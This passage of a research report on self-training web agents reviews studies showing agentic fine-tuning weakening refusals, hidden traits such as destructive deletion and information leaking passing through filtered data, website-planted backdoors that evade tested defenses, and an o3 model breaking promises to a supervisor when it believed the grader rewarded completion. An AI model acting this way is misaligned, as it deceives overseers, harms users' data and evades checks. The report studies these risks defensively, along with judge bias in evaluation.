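The results also depend on the number of rounds. After three rounds without the repair, SDPO had fallen below its first-round score in five of its six settings. It was still improving in the sixth, which was familiar household tasks with the 4-billion-parameter model. R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model performed best after three rounds, when several of the other experiments stopped.

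## Unsafe habits and hidden traits that pass through training data

A verifier checks whether an attempt did what the user asked, but fine-tuning trains the student to copy everything the agent wrote along the way. A thousand correct flight searches, for example, also teach the student to respond to every request by acting, never by asking a question or refusing. Correct trajectories can also pass on a trait of the teacher that isn't visible in the text, carry a trigger that an attacker planted, or teach the student to seek its judge's approval.

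### Harmless tasks that weaken refusals

Most chat models learn to refuse harmful requests before anyone turns them into agents. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, tested whether those refusals survive. They fine-tuned three open models on an ordinary web-navigation data set, then gave them 165 ordinary tasks from WebArena and 63 harmful ones from WebDojo, a benchmark they wrote for the purpose. Each cell shows the result before and after fine-tuning:

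| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed, of 63 | Harmful tasks refused, of 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4%, then 22.4% | 15, then 39 | 20, then 5 |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5%, then 17.0% | 17, then 34 | 2, then 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0%, then 7.3% | 9, then 36 | 2, then 8 |

All three models completed far more harmful tasks after training, but only Llama refused fewer. GLM and Qwen had hardly ever refused, so training mainly made them better at tasks they would already have attempted. Llama also became more capable. If it had still refused 20 tasks and completed the others at its new rate, it would have completed about 29. Greater skill therefore explains roughly 14 of its 24 additional harmful tasks, and fewer refusals explain the other 10.

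Refusals fell more consistently in programming. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned five models on code tasks, and all five refused harmful requests less often afterward. Gemini 2.0 Flash's refusal rate fell from 19.9 percent to 3.2 percent.

The first few words of a response seem to matter most in determining whether a model refuses. Every refusal by the original Llama on WebDojo began with "I cannot". Agent demonstrations begin with a step toward the goal, so training on them makes the model likely to open that way instead of with "I cannot". When the researchers forced the trained Llama to begin with "I can't", it refused all 63 harmful tasks, but its success on ordinary tasks fell from 22.4 to 10.3 percent.

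Their remedy, PING (Prefix Injection Guard), searches for a better opening for the agent's responses. GPT-4o proposes five openings in each of 20 rounds, and software scores each one on a few harmless and harmful tasks. The opening with the best combined score goes at the start of every response. Across the three web agents, this raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 68 points and lowered performance on ordinary tasks by about 2 points. The text's position made a large difference. Llama refused 79.4 percent of harmful tasks with the text at the start of its response, but only 14.3 percent with optimized text at the end of the user's request.

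PING's success suggests that fine-tuning suppresses refusals without erasing the model's knowledge of harm. But the search for PING's opening used other WebDojo tasks, so the opening may suit that benchmark unusually well. PING also works only at runtime, so anyone who downloads an open model can leave it out.

### Traits that the data never mentions

A teacher model can also pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in a 2025 paper, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers, then filter out everything except numbers and separators. A student model trained on these numbers, without seeing the instructions, names the cat more often than before when asked for its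 favorite animal.

The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student share a base model, and a simplified calculation shows why that could matter. Suppose the student starts with parameters $\theta_0$ and the teacher has $\theta_0+\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small change that includes the trait. Let $J$ describe how the outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in the parameters. One small training step of size $\eta$ toward the teacher's outputs, using squared error, moves the student by

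$$\Delta\theta\approx\eta J^{\top}J\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta\theta\approx\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

In the calculation, the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. The calculation doesn't predict how much of a particular trait the student picks up. It also fits a teacher changed by training better than one that is only given unusual instructions, like the cat lover. It fails when the teacher and student have different base models, because the same change in parameters can have an unrelated effect.

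Self-training always meets the condition that teacher and student share a base model. If each round continues from the latest agent, the two start out identical, so the teacher has no trait to pass on that the student lacks. The risk is greater when a developer finds a bad habit, deletes the examples that show it and restarts from the original model. The remaining examples might bring the habit back if the agent that had it produced them.

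However, Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small add-on whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4 percent of its answers when the system prompt matched the one in training, but in only 12.9 percent when there was none. Before training, the figure was 8.9 percent. A web agent usually keeps the same system prompt in training and in use, so the effect's dependence on the prompt offers little protection.

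### Two tests on agents

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tried the experiment with agents. They trained a teacher, a Llama model, on 150 tasks where deleting something is correct. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as recording the results of a test. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns, such as "remov" or "wipe". In each of three runs, a student that started from the same Llama model trained on the remaining plans, which numbered from 64 to 245.

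The researchers then let the students work with simulated files and accounts for up to eight turns. The tasks were ambiguous, such as dealing with a suspicious file, and the agents could investigate first and choose between archiving and deleting:

| Model | First choice was destructive | Episode ended with something destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 5.1% | 5.4% |
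| Student of a teacher trained to take reversible actions | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the teacher trained to delete | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The most useful comparison is with the reversible teacher, which trained on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with every deletion replaced by a reversible action such as archiving. Its student's rate of choosing a destructive action first was 20 points lower than that of the deletion teacher's student, and the format of the data can't explain that gap.

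The size of the effect is uncertain. In a simpler test with one response per task, the three runs gave rates of 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for the original model. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher averaged 25.5 percent, up from 16.2 percent before training, although one of its three runs fell below the starting rate. A shared base model therefore seems to strengthen the effect but may not be necessary.

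Dang and colleagues could not find what carries the trait. The filtering may play a part, because it removed between 39 and 84 percent of the deletion teacher's plans but almost none of the other teachers', so the student saw an unusual selection of tasks. A reviewer could read every remaining plan and find nothing wrong, because the information would lie in which plans were missing. Filtering can't be the full explanation, since the trait also passed between larger models whose data was left mostly intact. When a language model audited the filtered plans, it removed only 1 of 1,200, and the trait still passed.

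These plans are very different from web recordings. They average about 11 words and contain no web pages, and the students trained with LoRA. The students also mostly followed explicit instructions. When a task forbade deletion, they destroyed something in 0 to 3 percent of trials in nearly every setting.

Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, used longer records of tool use. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 of them, some including harmful steps such as shutting down another agent's program. Dixit trained Llama 3.3 70B on several versions and measured how often it leaked confidential information in an unrelated scenario:

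| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| A public tool-use data set | 7.3% |
| Harmless records written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless records written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Gemini's records with harmful steps | 24.9% |
| The same records with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference, while asking for harmless records from the start lowered the rate by about 9 points. This may be easier to explain than the number experiment, because a record written around a harmful plan may still have an odd order of steps or odd gaps after someone cuts the worst parts. Dixit tested one student model with LoRA and a single scenario prompt, and the trained models showed no scheming in a separate set of tests.

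Developers often cut or mask bad steps to save an otherwise good trajectory. That is reasonable for a wrong click, but Dixit's result suggests discarding the whole record when the step was unsafe. Dang and colleagues did discard whole records, and the trait still passed to the student, so they recommend testing both the teacher and the student on ambiguous tasks. For a web agent, such a task could be a request to tidy an inbox, where archiving and deleting are both plausible.

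### Triggers that an attacker plants

An attacker can also deliberately add a backdoor, which is a harmful behavior that appears only when the agent's input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests therefore don't reveal it. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studied backdoors that enter through an outside supplier's demonstrations, through an already backdoored base model, and through websites that manipulate the teacher while it collects data. Manipulated websites are a particular risk for web agents because the attacker needs no access to the data set.

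Poisoning a few percent of the training examples, and sometimes less, was enough to make agents leak a user's information in more than 80 percent of trials that included the trigger. The agents still completed ordinary tasks about as well as agents trained on clean data, so a benchmark score would not reveal the problem.

None of the defenses that Boisvert and colleagues tested was reliable:

- Four safety models screened the training data. The best result was 69 percent of the poisoned web examples caught with no false alarms, but the same model caught only 3 percent when the attacker had edited the demonstrations directly. The other three mostly missed the poisoned examples or flagged many clean ones too.
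- Two safety models watched the finished agent at work and made little difference.
- A detector that looks for unusual changes in the model's parameters caught every attack, but it also flagged at least 97 percent of harmless tasks.
- Further training on clean data left the backdoor in place.
- Reinforcement learning that rewarded completed tasks raised the success rate by about 10 points and left the backdoor unchanged.

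The last result also matters for filtered imitation, because a verifier that checks only the outcome will accept an attempt that completes the user's task but leaks information along the way. A check for side effects is more likely to catch the leak. Limiting the number of trajectories from any one site or supplier should also help. A single bad site has much less influence on a collection with one attempt per site, like InSTA, than on one built from 20 sites.

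### Learning to please the judge

An agent may also learn to seek the judge's approval instead of pursuing the user's goal. The two are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behavior whenever the judge rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believes. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the automatic grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. If the model follows the grader, the two copies will behave differently.

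They applied this to OpenAI's o3 at several stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and it can then complete its programming task only by breaking the promise:

| Stage of training | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | When it believed the grader rewards honesty |
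|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model's honesty depended mostly on its prediction of what the grader would favor. Its tendency to follow the grader also grew in tests of harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, but the trend was clear on only two of the four main programming tests.

*Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, suggests that more varied reinforcement learning makes such reward-seeking more likely. A plausible reason is that working out what the judge rewards helps on every website, whereas a trick specific to one site doesn't. If so, the variety that helps an agent handle new sites could also make it more likely to seek reward.

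Most of the web agents in this report learn by imitating accepted attempts, not by reinforcement learning. One piece of theory applies to both. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how training can spread a trait that nobody rewards. Let $s$ be 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which training changes the attempt's probability. The trait's average level $T$ then changes by

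$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The trait spreads if it is more common among the attempts that training favors, even if it did nothing to make them succeed. In rejection sampling, let $V$ be 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a rejected one, and let $a$ be the share accepted. If the new agent exactly reproduces the mix of accepted attempts, then $\omega=V/a$ and

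$$\Delta T=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(V,s)}{a}=P(s=1\mid V=1)-P(s=1)$$

Suppose an agent asks the user a question in 40 percent of its attempts. The filter accepts 50 percent of those attempts and 70 percent of the others, perhaps because tasks that call for a question are harder. After one round of training on the accepted attempts, the agent asks in 32 percent of its attempts, and after five rounds in 11 percent, although no one decided that it should stop asking. FaraGen1.5's safety gate could have a similar effect on live websites, because it discards the whole attempt when the agent asks about a login or a checkout.

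Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by using reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on correctness. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test, and the equation closely tracked this change.

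Filtered imitation probably produces less grader-pleasing than long reinforcement learning does, because it usually runs for a few rounds instead of hundreds of updates, and selection can't increase a behavior that never appears in the attempts. But a student model can copy the habit from a teacher. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues built a grader-pleasing model by supervised fine-tuning alone. They told a model to act for the grader, kept the attempts that did so, and had the model rewrite its reasoning to hide the instruction. The trained model favored the grader over the user by 81 points in one test of programming style. Because they, unlike people collecting ordinary web demonstrations, made their data to teach this habit, the experiment shows only that imitation can teach it.

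Filtering the teacher's written reasoning for remarks about graders is sensible, but it won't catch a habit that the teacher never puts into words. Hidden traits could also come from the judge. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can reach a student through a judge's scores, although an accept-or-reject verdict contains less information than a score.

### Examples of asking the user

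Developers can also add examples of the behavior they want. Awadallah and colleagues' earlier model, Fara-7B, learned only to stop at critical points. They paid special attention to these points for Fara-1.5, which learns to ask the user and then finish the task if the user agrees.

The critical-point test sorts requests into eight types, each with its own expected behavior:

| Permission to submit | Task details | Personal information | What the agent should do |
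|---|---|---|---|
| No | Incomplete | Missing | Ask for both, then ask permission |
| No | Complete | Missing | Ask for the personal information, then ask permission |
| No | Incomplete | Given | Ask for the details, then ask permission |
| No | Complete | Given | Fill in everything, then ask permission |
| Yes | Incomplete | Missing | Ask for what is missing, then submit |
| Yes | Complete | Missing | Fill in what the user gave, then submit |
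| Yes | Incomplete | Given | Ask for the details, then submit |
| Yes | Complete | Given | Fill in everything and submit |

Suppose a user writes, "Register me for the morning Python workshop on March 15." The request identifies the workshop but includes no name, email address or permission to submit. The agent should select the workshop, continue to the page that requires personal information, and ask for the name and email address. After filling them in, it should go to the last page, ask whether to submit, and do so only if the user says yes. Training on an attempt that invents an email address, or that submits correct information without asking, teaches the agent unsafe behavior.

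What a form will require can't be predicted from the request alone, so the judge that assigns the type also looks at screenshots of the pages the agent visited. The type is then added to the rubric for the attempt, and a separate check confirms that the agent behaved accordingly.

Awadallah and colleagues report that all three sizes of Fara-1.5 stop at critical points about as reliably as Fara-7B did, so learning to continue after approval doesn't seem to have weakened this behavior. The ordinary benchmarks are a weak test of how well the agent uses an answer, because no user is present. The software replies to every question with the same instruction to continue without inventing information or crossing a critical point.

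### Examples of refusing

Fara-1.5 also trains on two kinds of refusal. In one, an instruction is paired with an unrelated screenshot, so the model might be asked to click a button that isn't on the page, and the correct response is to decline. In the other, the task is harmful. A language model wrote these harmful tasks by varying the wording and context of examples from WebTailBench-Refusals, a set of 111 harmful requests. Together with general instruction-following examples, the refusals make up about 0.1 percent of the training data, or a few thousand examples.

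All three Fara-1.5 models refused all 111 requests in WebTailBench-Refusals, but their training examples were variants of the same requests. The result shows that the agents recognize harmful requests similar to those they were trained on, but new kinds could be harder to recognize. Awadallah and colleagues also ran an internal test with direct harmful requests and with web pages designed to redirect the agent. They say that Fara-1.5 improved on Fara-7B for the direct requests and remained robust to the manipulated pages, but they give no rates.

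It is also unclear how much of this comes from the 0.1 percent of examples that are refusals. The underlying Qwen models may already have refused many of the requests, and the critical-point examples may have taught the agents some caution. Training the same model with and without the refusal examples, then testing both versions on WebDojo, would show whether so small a share can offset the loss that Hahm and colleagues found. The test should also include ordinary tasks, because an agent that refuses too much would still get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

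## Checking whether the trained agent has improved

A higher benchmark score doesn't always mean a better agent. The agent may have learned what its judge accepts, or it may have been lucky on a few hundred tasks. To find out, a developer can first audit the training corpus and then test the agent with methods that don't depend on the corpus's verifier.

### Checking a random sample by hand

The most direct way to check a corpus is to have people judge a random sample. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *ANCHOR* for demonstrations in desktop software. Their system takes a successful run that people have checked, stops it partway, and has an agent pursue a new goal from there. A language model then verifies the result. Annotators judged 100 random trajectories taken after this step, without seeing the model's verdicts, and agreed with the model on 87.

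The 95 percent interval for that agreement rate is 79.0 to 92.2 percent. The Wilson interval gives these figures. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ items, with $z=1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Checking 400 trajectories instead of 100 would narrow the interval from about 13 points to 7.

If all 100 trajectories had passed the verifier, the audit implies that about 13 percent of the corpus, or 230 of its 1,777 trajectories, don't do what their instructions ask. If the sample also included rejected attempts, some of the 13 disagreements were good attempts that the verifier threw away. Wei and colleagues describe most of the disagreements as borderline. The audit also can't show whether the agent did what it was first asked to do, because a model may adjust the task along the way. For example, if the agent picks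 font size 19 instead of 20, the model can change the instruction to 19.

A developer can learn little about rare tasks from a single random sample. If flight bookings make up 1 percent of a corpus, a sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of containing none. A developer who cares about bookings should sample them separately.

Human labels need checking too. When two annotators labeled the same web attempts for Rosset and colleagues, they disagreed on the outcome in about a fifth of cases. One annotator later explained that they had given an agent credit for listing the services at a UPS pickup point. The services sounded normal, but no screenshot showed them. It therefore helps to have two people label each attempt before they see any verdict, then show them the verifier's reasons and keep both sets of labels.

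### Measuring what the corpus covers

An accurate corpus can still cover a narrow range of tasks. To generate varied tasks, Gupta and colleagues defined five kinds of user intent, 13 kinds of website, four levels of difficulty and four levels of ambiguity, which gives 1,040 combinations. After filtering, a developer can count how many finished trajectories fall into each combination.

The number of websites can be misleading if most trajectories come from a few of them. A better measure is the effective number. If site $i$ supplies a share $p_i$ of the trajectories, it is

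$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

A corpus spread evenly over 100 sites has an effective number of 100. If one site supplies half the trajectories and the other 99 share the rest equally, the effective number is only about 4.

The same formula works for actions, but if dragging falls from 0.5 percent of actions to zero, the effective number hardly changes, even though the agent may no longer be able to operate a price slider. Rare actions therefore need to be counted separately.

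### Recording which model did what

Each trajectory should also carry a record of the models that shaped it. The papers on ANCHOR and BrowserForge give most of this information for their corpora as a whole:

| Role | ANCHOR | BrowserForge |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed the tasks | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-VL-235B |
| Carried them out | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | An unnamed multimodal model |
| Judged the attempts | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
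| Rewrote the text | Qwen3-VL-32B (task descriptions) | Seed 2.0 Pro (reasoning) |
| Learned from the result | Qwen and GLM models | Qwen3.5 models |

In both cases, a Qwen model judged data that was then used to train other Qwen models. This is a reason to check whether the models share mistakes, though it doesn't show that the data is bad.

A record for each trajectory is more useful than a summary in a paper. If developers learn that one version of a judge misread sorted price lists, they can use the record to find the trajectories to check again. The record should include the judge's version and prompt, the date, and the instruction before and after any rewriting.

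### When one judge selects the data and grades the test

Suppose an agent truly succeeds at a share $\theta$ of its test tasks, and the judge has a false positive rate $f$ and a false negative rate $m$. On average, the measured success rate is

$$p=\theta(1-m)+(1-\theta)f$$

Suppose an agent completes 40 percent of its tasks, and the judge wrongly rejects 20 percent of those successes. If the share of failures that the judge wrongly accepts rises from 20 to 35 percent, the measured success rate rises from 44 to 53 percent, although the agent is no better. Training on attempts that the judge accepted can increase the share of failures it wrongly accepts, and a test graded by the same judge won't reveal this.

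Gupta and colleagues used the WebVoyager judge both to filter MolmoWeb's synthetic data and to grade MolmoWeb on the WebVoyager benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter MolmoWeb beat Fara-7B by 4.7 points on that benchmark, but by only 1.2 points on Online-Mind2Web, which uses a different judge. Using the same judge for filtering and grading would produce this pattern, but MolmoWeb also led by 16.1 points on DeepShop, a set of shopping tasks with its own judging prompt, so the shared judge can't explain all of its advantage.

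The problem gets worse when the judge also picks the best of several attempts. Gupta and colleagues estimate that MolmoWeb's WebVoyager score rises from 78.2 to 94.7 percent if it gets four attempts per task and the judge chooses among them. If a judge accepts 20 percent of failures and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of four failed attempts 59 percent of the time. Repeated attempts often fail in the same way, so the real figure is probably lower, but some of the gain may still come from the judge accepting failed attempts.

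For Fara-1.5, Awadallah and colleagues selected training data with their own verifiers but evaluated their teacher with a separate judge, WebJudge. The teacher scored 83 percent on Online-Mind2Web.

A different kind of bias can arise if the judge is related to the teacher. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained students on text answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models compare the students' answers. When GPT-4o and Gemini judged each other's students, each gave its own student a win rate about 24 to 28 percent above the average of the two judges' rates. There was almost no such effect between GPT-4o and Llama. Xue and colleagues argue that WebJudge has less of this problem because it mainly examines screenshots, which no language model wrote. The argument is weaker for the WebVoyager judge, which reads the agent's final answer.

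If people label enough of the attempts to estimate $f$ and $m$, a developer can correct the measured rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from medical screening:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p-f}{1-f-m}$$

With $f=0.3$ and $m=0.1$, a measured rate of 30 percent corresponds to no true successes. In this case, Lee and colleagues calculate that an interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 human-labeled examples, however many tasks the judge grades. The correction still works if the new agent succeeds more often than the old one, but not if training has changed $f$ or $m$, so the labeled examples should come from the agent being tested.

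### Training on the benchmark's websites

An agent can also do well on a benchmark because it has practiced on the same websites. Gupta and colleagues showed a language model all the WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web tasks for a given site and asked it for similar tasks that weren't just paraphrases. For Online-Mind2Web, they sometimes moved the new task to another site of the same kind. They say they wanted their tasks to be closer to those in the benchmarks.

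They also used the benchmarks to choose how to mix the data, trying several mixtures and keeping the one with the best balance of scores. Choosing this way inflates a score even if the agent never practiced on the test sites. If five versions of an agent are equally good and each truly succeeds at a third of tasks, the highest score from five independent tests of 300 tasks each will be about 3 percentage points too high on average. Testing all five on the same tasks reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

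By contrast, Tang and colleagues removed website addresses that overlap with their benchmarks, so BrowserForge's scores are better evidence of how an agent handles unfamiliar sites. The separation isn't complete, because two online shops with different addresses can be built with the same software and have almost identical filters and checkout pages.

Having the agent practice on popular sites is sensible if people will use it there. The developer can then report separate scores for sites in the training data and sites outside it, and use a third set of tasks to choose the final version.

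### How published scores change with the judge

Rosset and colleagues graded attempts by two agents a second time with the Universal Verifier, which scores an attempt against a rubric using the most relevant screenshots. The agents were Fara-7B and one built on GPT-5:

| Benchmark | Agent | Original judge | Universal Verifier, process | Universal Verifier, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 49.0% | 37.9% |
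| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 79.4% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 64.9% | 48.6% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 39.6% | 23.2% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 63.5% | 39.9% |

GPT-5 stays ahead throughout, but its lead on WebVoyager grows from 16 to 33 points. A lenient judge helps the weaker agent more, because that agent has more failures that the judge can mistake for successes. Microsoft helped develop both the verifier and Fara-7B, so the researchers had no obvious reason to make Fara-7B look worse.

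The lower scores depend partly on what counts as success. For the outcome score, an agent may round 5.95 dollars to 6 or book a table through OpenTable when the user mentioned Resy, but it may not make a false statement. The verifier failed one agent for reporting that a model had improved a captioning score by 6.2 percent when the page gave 2.8 percent.

The outcome score also counts an attempt as a failure if a website blocked the agent. That is right for estimating how useful the agent is today, but the process score is a fairer measure of its skill. Blocked websites can't explain the whole drop on WebVoyager, because even the process scores are 26 points lower for Fara-7B and 11 points lower for GPT-5.

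The Universal Verifier also makes mistakes, mostly by rejecting good attempts. Correcting for its error rates on the two sets of human-labeled Fara-7B attempts raises Fara-7B's score from 37.9 percent to between 49 and 55 percent. The same rates can't be right for GPT-5, which scored 71.0 percent, because a verifier that rejects 31 or 32 percent of successes would give even a perfect agent no more than 69 percent. The corrected figure for Fara-7B is therefore only a rough estimate, but it supports the view that the original 74.6 percent was much too high.

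### The earlier warning from Online-Mind2Web

Xue and colleagues found in 2025 that published scores overstated progress. They had people grade six agents on Online-Mind2Web, started each task on the website it named, and told the agents not to use Google Search. Browser Use completed 30.0 percent of the tasks, though its developers had reported close to 90 percent on WebVoyager. SeeAct, an agent from early 2024, completed 30.7 percent. Only OpenAI's Operator, at 61.3 percent, and Claude Computer Use 3.7, at 56.3 percent, did clearly better.

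Browser Use's drop reflects both harder tasks and stricter grading, so it doesn't measure the judge's error alone. Agents have also improved a lot since then. The result still shows why a developer should compare the old and new agents on the same tasks with the same judge.

An agent's measured success rate also depends on which model the judge uses. WebJudge put Operator's success rate at 71.8 percent when the judge used GPT-4o and at 58.3 percent when it used o4-mini. If a developer upgraded the judge's model between two tests, the resulting change in score could hide the effect of training or be mistaken for it.

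### The gap in BrowserForge's results

WebJudge-7B marked the 4-billion-parameter BrowserForge agent as successful on 33.3 percent of Online-Mind2Web's tasks. But when Tang and colleagues sorted 100 of the agent's attempts by how they ended, only 11 had finished the task or given a final answer. If a third of all attempts had ended that way, a random sample of 100 would almost never contain so few.

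The judge may have accepted many failures, although Xue and colleagues found that WebJudge-7B gave all six of their agents lower scores than people did. None of those agents had trained on BrowserForge data, so the judge's error rates may differ here.

The two figures may also measure different things. WebJudge doesn't read the agent's final answer, so it can accept an attempt that reached the right page and then kept scrolling until it ran out of steps. The sorting would count the same attempt as a failure. Which is right depends on the task. The page might satisfy a user who asked to see a list of used cars, but a user who asked for the lowest price received no answer. The 100 attempts may also have been unrepresentative or come from a different run.

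To settle the question, people could label the same 100 attempts and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts and with how each attempt ended. They would need to do the same for the original model's attempts, because its score may have a similar gap.

### Whether the gain could be luck

Setting aside errors by the judge, BrowserForge raised the number of successes from 77 to 100 out of 300, or from 25.7 to 33.3 percent. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

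$$\sqrt{\frac{0.257\times0.743}{300}+\frac{0.333\times0.667}{300}}\approx 0.037$$

The gain of 7.7 points is about 2.1 standard errors, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.4 to 14.9 points. That is reasonable evidence of some improvement, but it doesn't show whether the improvement is large. The 9-billion-parameter agent improved by a similar amount, from 29.3 to 38.0 percent, which makes it less likely that the gains are due to luck. The paper reports this second gain as 9.33 points, but the two scores differ by 8.67.

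Both agents attempted the same tasks, so a comparison task by task can be more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to statistics for testing language models, recommends this. If $b$ tasks are solved only by the new agent and $c$ only by the old one, the standard error of the difference on $n$ tasks is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the new agent solves 43 tasks that the old one failed and fails 20 that the old one solved. The gain is still 23 tasks, but the standard error falls to 2.6 points, so the gain is 2.9 standard errors. If the counts are instead 74 and 51, as independent results would give on average, the comparison is no more precise than before.

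Tasks on the same website can also succeed or fail together, for example because the site blocks the browser. Online-Mind2Web has about 2.2 tasks per site. If results on the same site had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error in the first calculation would grow by about 17 percent, and the same gain would equal only 1.8 standard errors.

Running the same agent twice shows how much results vary without any training. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of how agents handle parts of an interface, GPT-5 mini working from screenshots scored 52.5 percent in both runs, but 17.3 percent of the tasks had a different result the second time. A developer who looked only at which tasks changed might credit training with improvements that were due to chance.

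*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) traces such differences to randomness during execution, ambiguous instructions and variation in the agent's behavior. It argues for measuring how often an agent succeeds on all repeated runs of a task. An agent with a 60 percent chance of success on every task will succeed four times in a row on a given task only 13 percent of the time. An agent that always solves the same 60 percent of tasks has the same average score but is far more dependable on those tasks.

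Gupta and colleagues ran each test three to five times and averaged the scores. Averaging reduces the noise from individual runs, but not the uncertainty from having only a few hundred tasks. It also doesn't show whether training a second copy of the agent on the same data would produce the same gain.

### Signs to watch between rounds

In self-training, these checks need to happen after every round. The most important warning sign is a measured success rate that rises while the human-checked rate doesn't, as in the flight example where a shortcut spread from round to round. To detect this, people have to label a random sample of both accepted and rejected attempts, because they can't calculate the false positive rate from accepted attempts alone. With 100 failed attempts from each round, a rise in that rate from 20 to 35 percent would be about 2.4 standard errors.

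Another sign is that the agent uses fewer kinds of action. Suppose an agent's actions are 50 percent clicks, 25 percent scrolling, 15 percent typing, 5 percent going back and 5 percent dragging. Two rounds later, they are 70 percent clicks, 25 percent scrolling and 5 percent typing. The effective number of actions has fallen from 2.9 to 1.8. The agent may have received easier tasks, so the comparison should use the same tasks each time, including some that require dragging, hovering or scrolling inside a panel.

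Repeated actions are the third thing to count, because an increase in clicks that change nothing is evidence of a problem. A developer can apply the thresholds that Tang and colleagues used, such as four clicks on the same spot, to every attempt automatically, without a judge. The total number of steps is a poorer measure. Xue and colleagues found that failed attempts by three agents took nearly twice as many steps as successful ones, partly because of repetition. But Operator, the best of the six agents they tested, needed 2.6 times as many steps as a person even when it succeeded, because it explored the site and checked its own work. An increase in steps is therefore a reason to look at the recordings, but isn't enough on its own to show a problem.
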